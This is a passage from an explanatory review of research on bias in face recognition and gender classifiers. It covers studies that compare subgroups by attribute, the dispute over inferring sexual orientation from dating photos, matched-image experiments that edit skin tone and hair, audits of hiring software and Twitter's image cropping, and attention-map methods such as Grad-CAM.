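A second network, trained on equal numbers of people from four racial groups, had slightly smaller gaps. Yucer and colleagues conclude that balanced training data is not enough to remove the bias. That may be right, but the second network also had a different design and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balanced data.

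The study's most useful test compared 43 subgroups, each defined by a combination of skin, lip, eyelid, nose and hair type. Accuracy was highest, at 96.5 per cent, for people with the lightest skin, small lips, non-monolid eyes, a narrow nose and straight hair. It was lowest, at 78.9 per cent, for people with the darkest skin, full lips, non-monolid eyes, a wide nose and wavy hair. Many subgroups differ in only one attribute, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of each attribute's effect on accuracy.

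Yucer and colleagues' figures support their claim that monolid eyes always went with lower accuracy when the other attributes were the same, but not their similar claims about full lips and wide noses. Accuracy was lower for monolid eyes in all 11 available comparisons, by 3 to 15 percentage points. It was lower for full lips in 13 of 17 comparisons and for wide noses in 12 of 19, and the average difference for wide noses was close to zero. The two-point gap between wide and narrow noses in the simpler test may well have come from other attributes that wide-nosed people tended to have.

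The eyelid result also needs caution, because people with monolid eyes probably resemble one another in other ways that nobody labelled, such as face shape, and any of these could have confused the network. The gap also depended on the task. On another set of photographs, when a program had to pick the right person from a fixed list of known people, accuracy for monolid eyes was only about half a point lower.

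Accuracy varied more between categories of attributes than between racial groups. Yucer and colleagues take this as evidence of bias that racial groupings hide. Averages over large mixed groups do hide differences, but accuracy also varies more by chance in small groups, and several of the 43 subgroups each contained less than half a per cent of the data.

### Hair, beards, make-up and face shape

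Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, extended the list to 47 attributes, using MAAD-Face's labels for 3.3 million photographs of about nine thousand people. They tested two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, with the same network design and training photographs but different training objectives.

The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the share of same-person pairs that the model wrongly rejected when its threshold accepted one in a thousand different-person pairs.

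| Attribute | FaceNet, with | FaceNet, without | ArcFace, with | ArcFace, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe | 45.5% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Wavy hair | 41.0% | 34.2% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| No beard | 38.0% | 31.1% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Heavy make-up | 36.0% | 34.8% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Oval face | 45.2% | 45.1% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Square face | 31.4% | 41.5% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Necktie | 19.7% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

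Some of these gaps have a plausible explanation. A fringe may make a face harder to recognise because it covers part of it. A beard also covers part of the face, but both models did better on bearded faces, perhaps because men keep a beard for years and it helps to identify them. Terhörst and colleagues suggest a similar reason for ArcFace's result on make-up, since people who wear a lot of it may wear it in most of their photographs.

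A necktie would hardly appear in a picture cropped to the face, yet errors were less than half as common for people wearing one. Most of them are presumably men, but that does not seem to explain the whole difference, since FaceNet wrongly rejected 33 per cent of pairs for men in general and 20 per cent for people in ties. Terhörst and colleagues suspect that ties go with public appearances, where photographers take well-lit pictures from the front. The models quite possibly give the tie itself no weight.

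They then doubt this explanation because the necktie result passed their validity check, but that check can't detect better lighting. For each attribute, they drew random groups of photographs as large as the groups with and without it. If the error rates of the random groups differed by more than 10 per cent, they treated the attribute's result as invalid. This guards against gaps caused by unequal group sizes.

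Terhörst and colleagues also used this check to rule out a result that deserved attention. ArcFace wrongly rejected 16.7 per cent of pairs for Asian faces and 6.8 per cent for other faces, but they counted the result as invalid because the random groups differed too much. The smaller random group had the lower error rate, 6.0 per cent against 7.2 per cent for the larger, so unequal group sizes would have hidden part of the gap between Asian and other faces.

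Many of the attributes also occurred together. Lipstick, earrings and heavy make-up were common on faces with arched eyebrows and wavy hair. Square faces were mostly male, so their advantage may have been due to gender rather than face shape. The labels also came from neural networks, and pictures that cause errors in the labelling network may also cause errors in the model under test.

Comparing the two models avoids some of these problems. Wavy hair went with more errors in FaceNet and fewer in ArcFace, although both were tested on the same photographs. Bad lighting or wrong labels alone could hardly produce opposite results, so part of the effect must depend on the model. The effect can also depend on the threshold. ArcFace made fewer errors on blond people than on others at a lenient threshold, but more at a strict one.

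### Hair type and skin tone together

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) looked at combinations of attributes in ordinary scenes. Meta's benchmark contains 32,000 photographs of 50,000 people. Annotators in six countries labelled attributes including hair type and skin tone. They rated skin tone on the ten-point Monk scale because the Fitzpatrick scale distinguishes poorly between darker tones.

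One of the tests used Faster R-CNN, a model that draws boxes around the people in a picture. When a box had to match a person's position closely, the model found 85.0 per cent of people with the lightest skin tone and 80.4 per cent of those with the darkest. This gap depended heavily on hair. Between the three lightest and the three darkest tones, it was about 10 percentage points for bald people, 9 for people with dreadlocks and 6 for people with coily hair. It was one point or less for curly, wavy and straight hair, and the model did slightly better on darker skin when the hair was straight.

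An attribute bundle would produce this pattern of error rates, in which skin tone makes a difference only alongside certain hair types. The pattern could also arise without a bundle, because light-skinned people with dreadlocks are rare and the few in the benchmark may have been photographed in easier settings.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

The researchers in these studies could see the attributes they were comparing, but the causes of a result are harder to trace when a classifier predicts something that nobody can see. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used 35,326 photographs from an American dating website, whose users had stated whether they were seeking men or women. All the people studied were White. VGG-Face, a network built for face recognition, turned each photograph into an embedding,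 and Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier to predict sexual orientation from it. This classifier was in effect a probe, so its success could not show which part of the picture contained the information about orientation.

The classifier had to pick out the gay person from pairs of one gay and one straight person, so guessing would be right half the time. With one photograph of each person, it was right for 81 per cent of the pairs of men and 71 per cent of the pairs of women. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 per cent. Human judges did little better than chance.

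These percentages are easy to misread. Kosinski and Wang, in an *Author Note* last updated in 2022, give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men whom the five-photograph classifier ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. Labelling all 1,000 men straight would be correct 93 per cent of the time.

Kosinski and Wang describe the gay men's faces as more feminine on average, with narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads, and the lesbians' faces as more masculine. They connect this with a theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. But they also report differences in grooming and dress, such as lesbians wearing less eye make-up than straight women, and lesbians and straight men wearing baseball caps more often.

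Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that such habits could explain much of the result. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people and more often liked how they looked in them. Straight men under 31 were 75 per cent more likely than same-sex-attracted men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that hormones might explain the sparser facial hair, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties, which fits an explanation based on fashion better.

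The critics then tried to predict orientation from the survey answers alone. Their simplest rule for a pair of women was to guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and to flip a coin if both or neither do. If a share *p* of straight women and a share *q* of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the rule is right in a share

½ + (*p* − *q*) / 2

of pairs. It was right 63 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 26 percentage points in the use of eyeshadow. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70 per cent. The network had managed 71 per cent from one photograph. By contrast, guessing that the taller woman is the lesbian was right only 51 per cent of the time.

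A few habits, each a weak clue, can therefore identify a group about as well as the network did, but this does not show that the network used them. The critics also report no such calculation for men, for whom the network did considerably better.

### How a camera angle can look like a jaw

The position of the camera might explain why the faces seemed to differ in shape, which make-up and glasses cannot. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below and straight women from slightly above, while gay men and lesbians hold the camera level. A low camera makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, all features that Wang and Kosinski call masculine.

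Photographing a face from below changes its apparent proportions enough to matter. Suppose the camera is 50 centimetres from the middle of the face and 15 degrees below it, and the chin and forehead are 16 centimetres apart. The camera is then about 4 centimetres closer to the chin than to the forehead. Because closer things look larger, the jaw looks about 9 per cent wider relative to the forehead than it would from straight ahead. A habit of taking photos from below changes several facial measurements at once, in a consistent direction, and the result looks like a difference in bone structure.

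However, this part of the reply is conjecture. The critics inferred the angles from averaged faces, in which the straight men's nostrils were more visible than the gay men's. They did not measure the angles in individual photographs.

Kosinski and Wang argue that VGG-Face had learned to recognise the same person across different photographs, so it should rely on features that stay fixed. But its embeddings also carry information about features that change between photographs. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used them to tell happy from neutral expressions with 92 per cent accuracy, and to pick out every face turned to the right among 576 test images.

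They also report similar accuracy on Facebook pictures, which makes it unlikely that the classifier depended on something specific to dating sites. But people also choose their Facebook pictures, and the choice seems to matter. In an earlier study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, human judges identified gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58 per cent accuracy, but only 52 per cent when friends had posted the pictures.

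Kosinski and Wang also argue that the dating photographs were not especially revealing, at least to people, because human judges did no better on them than judges in other studies had done on standardised laboratory pictures. Yet in the same note they argue that people may miss cues that an algorithm can detect. If so, the judges could also have missed cues from grooming or posing.

Their best evidence that face shape matters is that predictions from the outline of the face alone were over 70 per cent accurate for men and over 60 per cent accurate for women. The outline doesn't include eyeshadow or lipstick, which suggests that make-up isn't the full explanation, but camera angle can still change the outline.

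Kosinski and Wang say that two other teams have replicated the result with their own photographs, one in Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) and the other in a 2022 paper. Successful replications make it hard to dismiss the original accuracy as a fluke of one dataset. They don't by themselves settle where the information comes from, since other people's profile pictures may reflect the same habits. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more generally that such studies strip the social context from something that is inherently social. (The section on attention maps returns to the dispute with artificially generated "gay" and "straight" faces.)

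The two sides are closer on privacy. Kosinski and Wang point out that a classifier that exposes gay people through their grooming still threatens them, particularly since many grooming choices are unconscious. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concerns remain. The source of the information matters much more for the claim about hormones than for privacy, because that claim depends on differences in the faces themselves.

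### Attributes that occur together

Comparing error rates cannot separate attributes that always appear together in the photographs. Suppose a model's error rate is

*e* = *a* + *b* × (dark skin) + *c* × (curly hair),

where each bracket is 1 if the person has the attribute and 0 otherwise. If everyone in the test set with dark skin also has curly hair, and nobody else does, the data reveal only the sum *b* + *c*. With an error rate of 25 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in the other, that sum is 20 percentage points. Skin could account for all of it, or hair could.

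Real collections come close to this. The 43 subgroups that Yucer and colleagues compared include none with the darkest skin and straight hair, and none with the lightest skin and curly hair. Only two of the nine subgroups with the darkest skin match a subgroup with the lightest skin in every other labelled attribute, and both consist of bald people.

If some people have one attribute without the other, a statistical model can in principle separate the two effects, but the estimate depends on those few people. If the attributes have a correlation of *r*, estimating each effect as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes takes roughly 1 / (1 − *r*²) times as many photographs, or about five times as many at a correlation of 0.9.

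More photographs would eventually solve that problem, but only for labelled attributes. If parliamentary photographers light some faces better than others and nobody records the lighting, its effect will be mistaken for an effect of skin tone, hair or whatever else correlates with it, however large the collection.

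## Experiments that change one attribute of a face at a time

When everyone with dark skin in a test set also has curly hair, comparing error rates shows only the combined effect of skin and hair. An experimenter can separate the two by lightening the skin in each picture and leaving the hair unchanged. Any change in the error rate is then due to skin. Lighting can't explain the change, even if nobody recorded it, because it is the same in the original and edited pictures. Pictures made to differ in one chosen attribute and match in everything else are called matched images.

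The idea of changing one attribute at a time is older than computer vision. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a well-known experiment in which academics assessed applications for a laboratory manager job that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer". They favoured John, and only the name could explain it. Changing the length of somebody's hair in a photograph without changing anything else is much harder than swapping a name on a CV, and most objections to the experiments on faces are about whether the researchers changed only the attribute they meant to.

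### Changing skin tone in real photographs

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated why commercial gender classifiers do worst on darker-skinned women. All ten authors worked at IBM Research, and they tested IBM's own product, Watson. They collected 1,204 portraits from the six parliaments used in *Gender Shades* and labelled the skin as dark or light themselves. In August 2018, Watson correctly classified 82.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5 per cent of every other group.

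To change the skin, the researchers separated each pixel's brightness from its colour. Light and dark skin in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers changed only the brightness. Their simpler method added a constant to the brightness values, which was fast but did not always look natural. A slower method, optimal transport, gave the skin in one portrait the same distribution of brightness values as the skin in another, while changing the picture as little as possible. They used ten portraits with a range of skin tones as the targets to match.

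Watson outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means "male". When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin of the darker-skinned women, the score changed by no more than 0.1 for 87 per cent of them with the simpler method and 77 per cent with the slower one. When they darkened the skin of the lighter-skinned women, the figures were 96 and 92 per cent. They conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect on the label.

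The darkening test is strong evidence that dark skin alone did not cause Watson's errors. If it had, darkening the skin in the photos of the 296 lighter-skinned women should have produced about 50 errors. The slower darkening method produced two new errors, and the simpler one produced none.

The lightening test gave a less clear result. Watson had mislabelled about 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women, and lightening their skin with the slower method corrected 9 of those labels, roughly a quarter. The paper doesn't report how many women were labelled correctly before lightening but wrongly after it. The average score also moved towards "female", by a small but statistically significant amount. Perhaps skin tone has a small weight, which changes the label only when a woman's other attributes have already brought her score close to the threshold.

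The test could also have understated the weight of skin tone in two ways. First, the researchers averaged each woman's score over all the lightened versions of her portrait, including those that had hardly changed. Second, most scores were close to 0 or 1, where they barely move. If Watson converts a sum into a probability with the usual logistic function, a change that moves one face from 0.99 to 0.95 would move a face at 0.50 to 0.16.

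### Short hair and dark skin

Looking through Watson's mistakes, Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the darker-skinned women it had mislabelled had short hair. They sorted all the women in the portraits by hair length and found that Watson's accuracy differed considerably:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

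In these portraits, 72 per cent of the darker-skinned women were counted as having short hair, against 46 per cent of the lighter-skinned women. Hair length is therefore a confounder, since it varies with skin tone and may also affect the label.

A rough estimate from the table is that hair length, measured simply as short or long, explains less than a third of the gap. Weighting the accuracies by the shares of short and long hair in each group gives about 80 per cent for darker-skinned women and 95 per cent for lighter-skinned women. Both are a few points below the overall accuracies that the paper reports, so its figures are not entirely consistent. If as few darker-skinned women as lighter-skinned women had short hair, accuracy for darker-skinned women would rise to 84 per cent, and the gap would shrink from about 15 points to 11.

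Muthukumar and colleagues found the available tools for editing hair unconvincing, so they trained two new classifiers on pictures cropped so tightly that no hair was visible. One used an embedding from Watson, and the other used an embedding from a separate face recognition network. The classifiers were still 14 to 20 points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women. The researchers infer that hair is not the cause of the gap either.

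That claim goes further than the experiment allows. The experiment shows that a gap of this size can arise without hair, but a classifier that never had access to hair has to rely on other attributes, so hair may still have contributed to the gap in the original product. Similarly, when one of the nine weak attributes discussed earlier is deleted, most of the information remains in the others.

To find other candidates, the researchers trained their own network on CelebA and searched each portrait for a minimal set of features from which the network would still give the same label. This set usually contained the eyes, cheeks and pink or red lips for women, and the nose and forehead for men. They suggest that the accuracy gap arises because these features differ between women of European and African descent, and because the celebrities in the training pictures wear a lot of make-up. This is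 plausible, but they did not test whether changing the lips or make-up in a portrait affected accuracy. Their network was also less accurate than Watson, at only 70.5 per cent on darker-skinned women, and may have relied on different attributes.

### Generating faces in matched grids

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, avoided the problem of editing hair by generating pictures of people who do not exist. All four authors were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, part of a company that sells face analysis software, and two also had university affiliations. They tested two classifiers of their own rather than commercial products, partly because companies can change a product without notice, which would prevent others from repeating the test.

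A face generator turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face, and similar lists usually give similar faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs from Flickr. They paid people to rate the faces and, for each attribute, fitted a linear model that predicted the ratings from the generator's input numbers. The coefficients of the hair-length model gave a direction, and moving any face's numbers in that direction should make its hair longer.

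But when the researchers shortened the hair in this way, the faces also became more masculine, presumably because short hair and masculine features tend to occur together in the generator's training photographs. They corrected this by making the directions orthogonal, removing from each direction the part it shares with the others.

For example, let **h** be the direction for longer hair and **g** the direction for a more feminine face, each with a length of one. To measure their overlap, multiply their numbers pair by pair and add up the products, which is written **h**·**g**. Suppose this comes to 0.6, so that a step along **h** also raises the predicted femininity of the face by 0.6. The corrected direction is

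**v** = **h** − 0.6**g**

The overlap of **v** with **g** is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a step along **v** leaves the predicted gender unchanged. Its overlap with **h** is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the step still lengthens the hair, but by less than a step along **h** would. The researchers take larger steps to compensate.

The correction works only for attributes that somebody has rated, and only as well as the linear models predict the ratings.

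Balakrishnan and colleagues used these directions to build 1,000 grids of eight faces each, for a total of 8,000 pictures. For each grid, they took a random face, moved it to a neutral point between light and dark skin, short and longer hair, and male and female, and generated all eight combinations of the three attributes.

Five people then rated every picture on how fake it looked and on seven attributes: gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling. Including the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, there were about 520,000 ratings, which cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total. The analysis used these ratings as the correct answers, even when they differed from the generator's settings. In one grid, for instance, a face was meant to be a woman but the raters saw a man, so it counted as a man.

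The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or had ambiguous gender, skin tone or hair length. They also removed children and teenagers because they wanted to compare the results with portraits of parliamentarians. That left 5,335 adult faces. Removing a third of the pictures left many grids incomplete, so they compared groups of faces rather than the eight versions of each face.

### Which attributes predicted errors

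Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers with the same network design, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace. On portraits of real parliamentarians, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as did the commercial products in *Gender Shades*.

On the generated faces, both made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women. Hair length made almost no difference for men. Skin tone had no consistent effect. Among long-haired women, for example, the error rates for light and dark skin did not differ significantly.

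The researchers then used a logistic regression to estimate the effect of each attribute with the others held fixed. If *e* is the probability that a classifier gets a face wrong, the regression has the form

log(*e* / (1 − *e*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₁₇*x*₁₇

Each *x* is 1 if the face has a certain property, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 if not. Each coefficient β is the amount that property adds to the logarithm of the odds of an error. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate from 5 to 12.5 per cent, or from 20 to 40 per cent.

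Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all had significant effects on errors. The effect of skin tone was negligible.

Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length explains the apparent skin-tone bias found with the parliamentary portraits. Few of the men in those portraits have long hair, and the researchers say almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that tends to label short-haired people "male" will therefore make most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women, even if it ignores skin tone.

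The parliamentary results suggest that an engineer could improve the classifier by adding more darker-skinned women to the training set. The results on generated faces suggest instead adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and perhaps older people.

The authors acknowledge a weakness in the regression, which treats the effects of the attributes as separate. In their data, skin tone interacted with hair length, and age interacted with gender. For example, the classifier trained on CelebA often labelled young boys, including babies, "female". A negligible coefficient for skin tone means that its average effect was close to zero, but skin tone could still matter for some combination of attributes.

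### Why an error effect is not a weight

The coefficients measure how each attribute changes the error rate, so they don't show how heavily the classifiers rely on that attribute. Suppose long hair strongly raises a classifier's "female" score. Changing short hair to long lowers the error rate from 12 to 2 per cent for women and raises it from 2 to 12 per cent for men. In a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the overall error rate is 7 per cent for both hair lengths, so the measured effect is zero even though the classifier relies heavily on hair.

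A classifier's reliance on skin tone could be hidden in the same way if dark skin pushed scores towards "male", as the Face++ results in *Gender Shades* suggested it might. Balakrishnan and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting error rates for men and women separately, and they found no consistent effect of skin tone among women. But a shift in the score causes an error only if it moves a face across the threshold, and they had removed faces of ambiguous gender, which are the most likely to be close to it.

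Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, came closer to measuring the weight of each attribute. They too altered generated faces, but they recorded how a smile classifier's output changed, whether or not it was correct. Several of the altered attributes affected its predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that this earlier approach assumes the generator changes only one attribute at a time, and they collected human ratings to check this in their own work. The ideal experiment would use human ratings to check the edits and measure how the classifier's score changes.

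Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that their measurements describe the classifier itself and therefore hold for any population. This would be reasonable for weights, at least if the attributes add up, but it is doubtful for effects on errors. Short hair will cause many more mistakes in a group of women whose scores are near the threshold than in a group whose scores are far from it.

### Whether the two studies disagree about hair

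Muthukumar and colleagues say that hair does not explain the accuracy gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women, while Balakrishnan and colleagues say that it probably does. Their findings are largely compatible because they ran different tests. Muthukumar and colleagues used cropped pictures and showed that a classifier can have the gap without any information about hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues used generated faces and showed that classifiers with access to hair make more mistakes on short-haired women.

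Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap hair explains in an ordinary classifier. Watson's results suggest that hair doesn't explain all of it, because even among short-haired women, Watson was 15 points less accurate on those with darker skin than on those with lighter skin.

However, the two studies must have defined "short hair" differently. Muthukumar and colleagues classed 46 per cent of the lighter-skinned women in the parliaments as short-haired, while Balakrishnan and colleagues classed almost none of them that way. The broader definition may well have put lighter-skinned women with bobs in the same group as darker-skinned women with closely cropped hair. If so, hair length could still account for some of the remaining 15 points.

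The best test would be to give Watson portraits that differ only in hair, but neither team did this. For now, the most likely explanation is that hair length accounts for part of the gap and facial features for some of the rest.

The two studies agree more closely about skin tone, which neither found to have much effect on its own. This agreement is somewhat convincing because their methods have different flaws. One team edited real photographs and tested a commercial product, while the other generated whole faces and tested its own classifiers. Both teams worked for companies that sell this kind of software and may have welcomed the result, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. Neither team denied that the classifiers worked worse for darker-skinned women. Their experiments concern the cause of that gap, and a woman whom a product mislabels is no better off if the cause is her hair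 or face shape rather than her skin tone.

### Edits that change too much

The generator sometimes changed attributes that the researchers did not intend to change. When they lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard. A beard makes a "male" label more likely, which could explain why the classifiers did not make more errors on long-haired men. This result is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers ignored men's hair length. The regression can adjust for beards because people had rated them, but the simple comparison of error rates can't.

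Earrings are a more serious problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered after collecting the ratings that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. If the classifiers associate earrings with women, they would have made darker-skinned women easier to classify and could have cancelled out a real effect of dark skin, as Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt their result on skin tone, but it doesn't apply to the photographs that Muthukumar and colleagues edited.

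The generator's output also depends on the faces it was trained on. StyleGAN2 tended to produce White-looking faces, and the researchers had to steer it towards others. When it darkens a face, it may keep a nose, lips and jaw that are more common among White people. In that case, the test measures the effect of darker skin on much the same face, whereas parliamentarians from Senegal and Finland differ in many ways besides skin colour. A classifier could pass the test and still do badly on Senegalese women because of their facial features, the explanation Muthukumar and colleagues favour.

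Tests on generated faces can give misleading results. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited programs that score how good a picture looks. It changed the lightness of skin pixel by pixel, because rewriting an image generator's text prompt also changes the composition, lighting and pose. On faces from the generator SDXL, the programs seemed to have a large preference related to skin tone, with a value of −0.211 on the paper's measure. On real photographs the value was +0.032, so the preference nearly vanished and changed direction. These programs were not gender classifiers, but the result is a good reason to repeat any test of generated faces on real ones.

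### Clothing and backgrounds in job interviews

Matched images also work for testing commercial products. In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk used them to test a Munich start-up's software, which assigned personality profiles to job applicants based on short videos. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the method without naming the company. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* identifies the company as Retorio.

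The journalists made several hundred clips in two ways. An actress answered the same interview questions with the same words and manner in different outfits, and video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor. The digital edits are better evidence because even a good actress can't repeat a performance exactly, and small differences in her voice or expression might affect the scores.

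Retorio's software gave the same person very different personality scores when the background changed. According to Inverse, the actress scored lower for conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower for neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Retorio replied that such things also count in a normal job interview. It thereby conceded that the software responds to them, but didn't explain why an employer should judge someone's conscientiousness by their glasses.

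Retorio says on its *Culture assessment* page that it has tested its models on collections such as FairFace, and that the results do not depend on skin colour, gender or age. That could be true, but similar average scores for different groups in FairFace would not show how a headscarf affects the score of the woman wearing it. Retorio also says that it includes only factors within the applicant's control. A headscarf is arguably one of those, but it is closely associated with religion, which the same page lists as a legally protected characteristic.

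Bayerischer Rundfunk later tested four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. Across more than 3,000 photographs, the services tended to rate women as more suggestive than men. This could have been due to the women's bodies, poses or clothes, so a male reporter stood bare-chested in front of a camera. Two of the services gave him a low rating, but both rated the video as very suggestive after he put on a black bra, which covered more of his chest. His gender and body had not changed, so the bra must have raised the rating, though a test of one man can't show how large the effect usually is.

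### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically. Its model predicted which parts of a picture people would look at and centred the crop on the point with the highest score. After users complained that it cut out Black faces, the company studied the model. In the summer of 2021, Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* announced a contest inviting outsiders to do the same, and released the model and the cropping code. Twitter was already withdrawing the feature by then, and had begun showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones in May, according to a company post republished by Predictive Analytics World.

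The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL in Switzerland, generated faces and altered their apparent skin tone, age, weight and femininity. Sims (2021), in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, reports that the model favoured lighter skin in 37 per cent of cases, stereotypically feminine features in about a quarter, and younger or slimmer faces in 18 per cent. Sims doesn't report what happened in the other cases, so the first figure doesn't mean that the model favoured darker skin in the remaining 63 per cent.

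Kulynych acknowledged several limitations. Differences in the backgrounds might have affected the scores. A single person judged how the faces differed, so the results reflect that person's idea of what looks feminine or young. The study also couldn't establish which attribute mattered most.

Another entry avoided the problem of imperfect edits by using emoji, whose skin-tone versions are usually identical apart from colour. Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, found that the model was more likely to keep emoji with lighter skin, as The Next Web (2021) reported. However, a model may treat cartoons differently from photographs.

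Twitter's own study had found smaller differences in real photographs, with a preference of 8 per cent for women over men and 4 per cent for White people over Black people. The percentages measure different things, but matched images should give larger effects. Suppose lighter skin adds 1 point to a score that otherwise varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a matched pair nothing else differs, so the lighter face always scores higher. In a pair of unrelated photographs, other differences usually decide the outcome, and the lighter face scores higher only about 53 per cent of the time. Matched images are very good for detecting that an attribute affects the score, but they can exaggerate how often it decides the outcome for real photographs.

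Twitter's cropping rule exaggerates small weights in a similar way. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the company's own paper, notes that choosing the single highest-scoring point can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in who gets cropped out. For example, a face that scores 0.80 is cropped out in favor of one that scores 0.81. Twitter could have reduced this harm without retraining the model by showing both faces.

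*Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) later ran Twitter's model on standardised portraits of 739 real people and ranked them from 22,500 pairwise comparisons, using a rating system like the one for chess players. People with light, reddish skin tended to rank above people with dark, yellowish skin. Because the portraits showed different people rather than edited versions of the same person, other features may have contributed. But the importance of hue suggests a gap in the experiments on gender classifiers, because Muthukumar and colleagues changed only the brightness of the skin and so couldn't detect a response to its hue.

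## Attention maps and the regions a classifier relies on

An attention map is a heat map laid over a picture to show which regions most affected a model's output. (It is different from an attention head, which is a component of some networks.) Researchers can use attention maps without first choosing which attributes to test, as they must in experiments with matched images. Making a map usually requires access to the network's internal calculations, so the usual methods don't work on a commercial product that returns only a label or a score.

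### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what became the most popular method. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer turns the picture into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but the grid still corresponds to positions in the picture.

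The method first calculates how much the score *y* for a chosen label would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all *Z* cells of feature map *A*ₖ gives that map a single coefficient:

αₖ = (1 / *Z*) Σ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its coefficient, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

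*L* = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. The first is (4, 2, 0, 0), with a coefficient of 0.5 for the label "female", and the second is (0, 2, 4, 0), with a coefficient of −0.5. The weighted sum is (2, 0, −2, 0), and setting negative values to zero gives the heat map (2, 0, 0, 0). The second cell is blank because the evidence for and against "female" cancels out, and the third is blank because it contains only evidence against. A beard that pushes a score strongly towards "male" can therefore be invisible on a map for "female", and the researcher would need to make a map for "male" to see it.

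The maps are also coarse. In VGG, one of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which may contain both an eyebrow and part of the eye below it.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and then used Grad-CAM to diagnose it. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier often labelled female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping its size the same, test accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The maps had helped to identify a real problem, but they could not show whether the classifier relied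 on hair length, make-up or face shape, and rebalancing the training set would have helped in any of these cases.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so it can be misleading when a score has already levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, *x*, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, as if the input had no effect, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Face classifiers often have this problem because many of their scores are close to 0 or 1.

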